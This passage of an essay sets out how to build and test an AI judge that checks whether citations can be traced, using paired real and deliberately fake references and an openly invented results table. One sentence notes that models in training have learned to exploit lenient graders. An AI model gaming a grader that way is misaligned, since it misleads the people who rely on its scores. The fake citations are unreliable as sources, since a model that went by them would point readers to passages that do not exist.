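The paired method seems the best starting point for references, because a judge can learn from examples which differences matter. Suppose a journal requires that readers be able to trace every claim to its source. Its editors would first list what a reference does, much as UNCITRAL's drafters did for paper documents. A reference identifies a work, helps the reader find a copy, points to the relevant passage and credits the author. Crediting the author doesn't matter for tracing a claim, and a reference to a short article may not need to point to a passage.

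The editors would then collect forms from different periods and match every real reference with a fake in the same form.

| Form | Traceable | Untraceable |
|---|---|---|
| Page numbers shared by all editions | Plato's cave: *Republic* 514a | *Republic* 714a, a number beyond the end of the dialogue |
| Author, title, publisher and year | A. J. Ayer, *Language, Truth and Logic* (Gollancz, 1936) | An invented title with the same author, publisher and year |
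| Journal, volume and page | The structure of DNA: *Nature* 171 (1953), 737 | The same volume with the page of an unrelated article |
| Web address from 1999 | An address that still leads to the source | An address that now leads to something else |
| DOI | A DOI that resolves to the cited article | A DOI that resolves to a different article |

Half the references in each form are fake, so a judge that looks only at the form will be right half the time. If all the fakes had DOIs, the judge could learn that old-looking references are always real. The set should also include harder fakes, such as a reference that cites *Republic* 327a for the cave. That passage exists, but it is the opening of the dialogue and doesn't mention the cave.

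Each pair in a second set would contain two citations of the same source in different forms, such as a DOI and a journal page, with the same verdict for both. Together, the two sets would teach the judge that a change of form matters only if it stops the reader from finding the source.

Some of the raw material already exists. *Digging Up Citations* (Foppiano and Boulanger, 2026) describes a dataset of references from law and the humanities, where authors often cite in footnotes and mix references with commentary. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Reference Extraction and Parsing* (2026) lists others, including GIANT, a set of Crossref records rewritten in many citation styles. GIANT could teach a model about differences in style, but not about works that nobody has registered with Crossref. Researchers built these datasets to train programs that find and parse references, so the editors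 would have to add the fakes.

People should label the references by trying to find each source. Zangooei and colleagues could rely on a second language model to check their pairs, but a model that didn't recognise Stephanus numbers might discard exactly the examples this dataset needs.

### Testing on forms the judge hasn't seen

If the editors split the references at random, every form will appear in both training and testing, and a good score will be weak evidence that the judge can handle other forms. They should keep some forms only for the test, such as law reports, archive shelf marks and the page numbers that scholars use for Aristotle. They should also reserve whole periods, for instance by training on references from before 1950 and after 2000 and testing on those in between. All references to the same work belong on the same side of the split, because otherwise the judge could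 pass by using what it memorized in training about which works exist.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) reports a test of this kind on a different problem, training models to act in line with the principles they state. The researchers trained models on eight of ten categories of request, and consistency also improved on the two they held back.

Even so, a form that the editors leave out may not be new to the model. The page numbers used to cite Aristotle, for example, were probably in its training data from the web. A stricter test would use a form that appeared after the training data ended. The editors could also invent an archive, explain its numbering in the policy and give the judge the archive's catalogue. No published test of reference checkers seems to have used either method.

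The editors then need to look at the results for each form. The following figures are invented.

| Form | Real references wrongly rejected | Fakes wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DOI | 8 of 800 (1%) | 16 of 800 (2%) |
| Web address | 5 of 100 (5%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Old book without a DOI | 12 of 80 (15%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Aristotle page number, held out | 18 of 20 (90%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| All | 43 of 1,000 (4.3%) | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) |

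The judge is right about 96% of the time overall but rejects nearly every real reference to Aristotle. It also rejects every fake one, but that is little evidence of accuracy, because it rejects almost anything in that form. Averages from real tests can hide weaknesses too. In Peng and colleagues' tests on coding work, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0 overall but only 72.1 on requirements about tool use.

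Twenty real references are enough to reveal a failure this large, but not to show that a judge is reliable. A judge that made no errors on 20 references could still have a true error rate of up to about 14%. If it made no errors on 300, that upper limit would be about 1%.

### When the judge can't tell

Sometimes the judge can't tell whether a reference complies, because the catalogue is offline, the form is unfamiliar, or the policy is unclear about whether the form counts. If the judge can only answer yes or no, it has to guess, and the author can't distinguish a guess from a finding. A third verdict, "cannot tell", lets the judge pass the case to a person. Liao and colleagues gave their judges a similar option, "unsure", and the trained model still used all three answers.

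How often the judge should send references for review depends on the loss from each kind of error. If a reference has probability p of being traceable, rejecting it has an expected loss of p times the loss from a false rejection, and accepting it has an expected loss of 1 − p times the loss from a false acceptance. The judge should send the reference for review when the loss from a review is smaller than both. For example, if a review takes 10 minutes, a false rejection wastes 60 and a false acceptance wastes 120, the judge should send a reference for review when p is between about 17% and 92%.

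This works only if the judge's probabilities are accurate, and they may not be for unfamiliar forms. Another warning sign is disagreement. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, ask several raters whether a policy permits a particular case and calculate

disagreement = 4m(1 − m)

where m is the average answer, from 0 for no to 1 for yes. Suppose that ten raters consider whether "a persistent identifier" includes a Stephanus number. If six say yes and four say no, the score is 0.96. If nine agree, it is 0.36. The score is also high if every rater is undecided, and the researchers can separate this from disagreement between raters.

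Language models can stand in for the raters, although Dong and colleagues have compared the models' scores with people's in only one policy area. Models may also all make the same mistake. If none recognises Stephanus numbers, they may all reject the Plato reference. The system should therefore also refer any form of compliance on which nobody has tested the judge, however confident the judge seems.

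Who should decide depends on what is missing. A librarian or specialist can find out whether a source exists. If the policy is unclear, the editors responsible for it should settle the question. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that when a model settles the meaning of a disputed term, power moves from people who must justify their decisions to the companies that design and deploy the model. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) points to a precedent in agency law, which sometimes requires people acting on someone's behalf to ask that person for clarification.

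A verdict of "cannot tell" shouldn't count against the author while the case awaits review. The journal should also track how often the judge gives this verdict for each form, because if every classicist has to wait for a review and no chemist does, the journal has only replaced false rejections with delays.

Kolt and colleagues also describe proposals for AI systems to consult a collection of earlier decisions. A journal could use its own decisions to update the judge:

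1. The reviewer records the reference, the decision and the reason for it.
2. The editors decide whether it applies to one reference or to the whole form.
3. If it applies to the whole form, they add the form to the policy, so that a judge that reads the policy can use it immediately.
4. They collect more real references in that form and make a fake to match each one.
5. They add most of these pairs to the training data and keep the rest for testing.
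6. After retraining, they test the judge again on all the older forms.

The fakes in step 4 are essential because if the editors added only accepted exceptions, each round of training would make the judge more lenient, and a cheat could exploit the newest accepted form. The editors should also review a random sample of rejected references, because many authors won't appeal.

### When a fixed marker is better

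Training models to judge by a rule's purpose takes work, and some rules don't need it. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment, but they name three situations in which clear rules make more sense.

One case for applying a rule literally is when errors could do so much harm that people must be able to predict and check every decision. A blood bank should reject a sample without the patient's number, even if the name is legible, because a mix-up could kill someone. The rule will cause some false rejections, but a nurse can usually take another sample.

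Individual judgment may also not be reliable enough. An editor whose judge fails on held-out forms would do better to accept a short list of markers and send everything else to a person. The same approach suits a small journal that can't afford to build and maintain a dataset.

The third case is when flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the decision. Models in training have likewise learned to exploit lenient graders. A developer who rewards a model for its references may therefore prefer to require a matching DOI and leave out questions whose best sources don't have one.

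A fixed marker is also the better choice when the marker itself is needed for the task. For example, a program that links articles through their DOIs can't use a Stephanus number, even if a reader could easily follow it. The journal can still publish the reference without a link.
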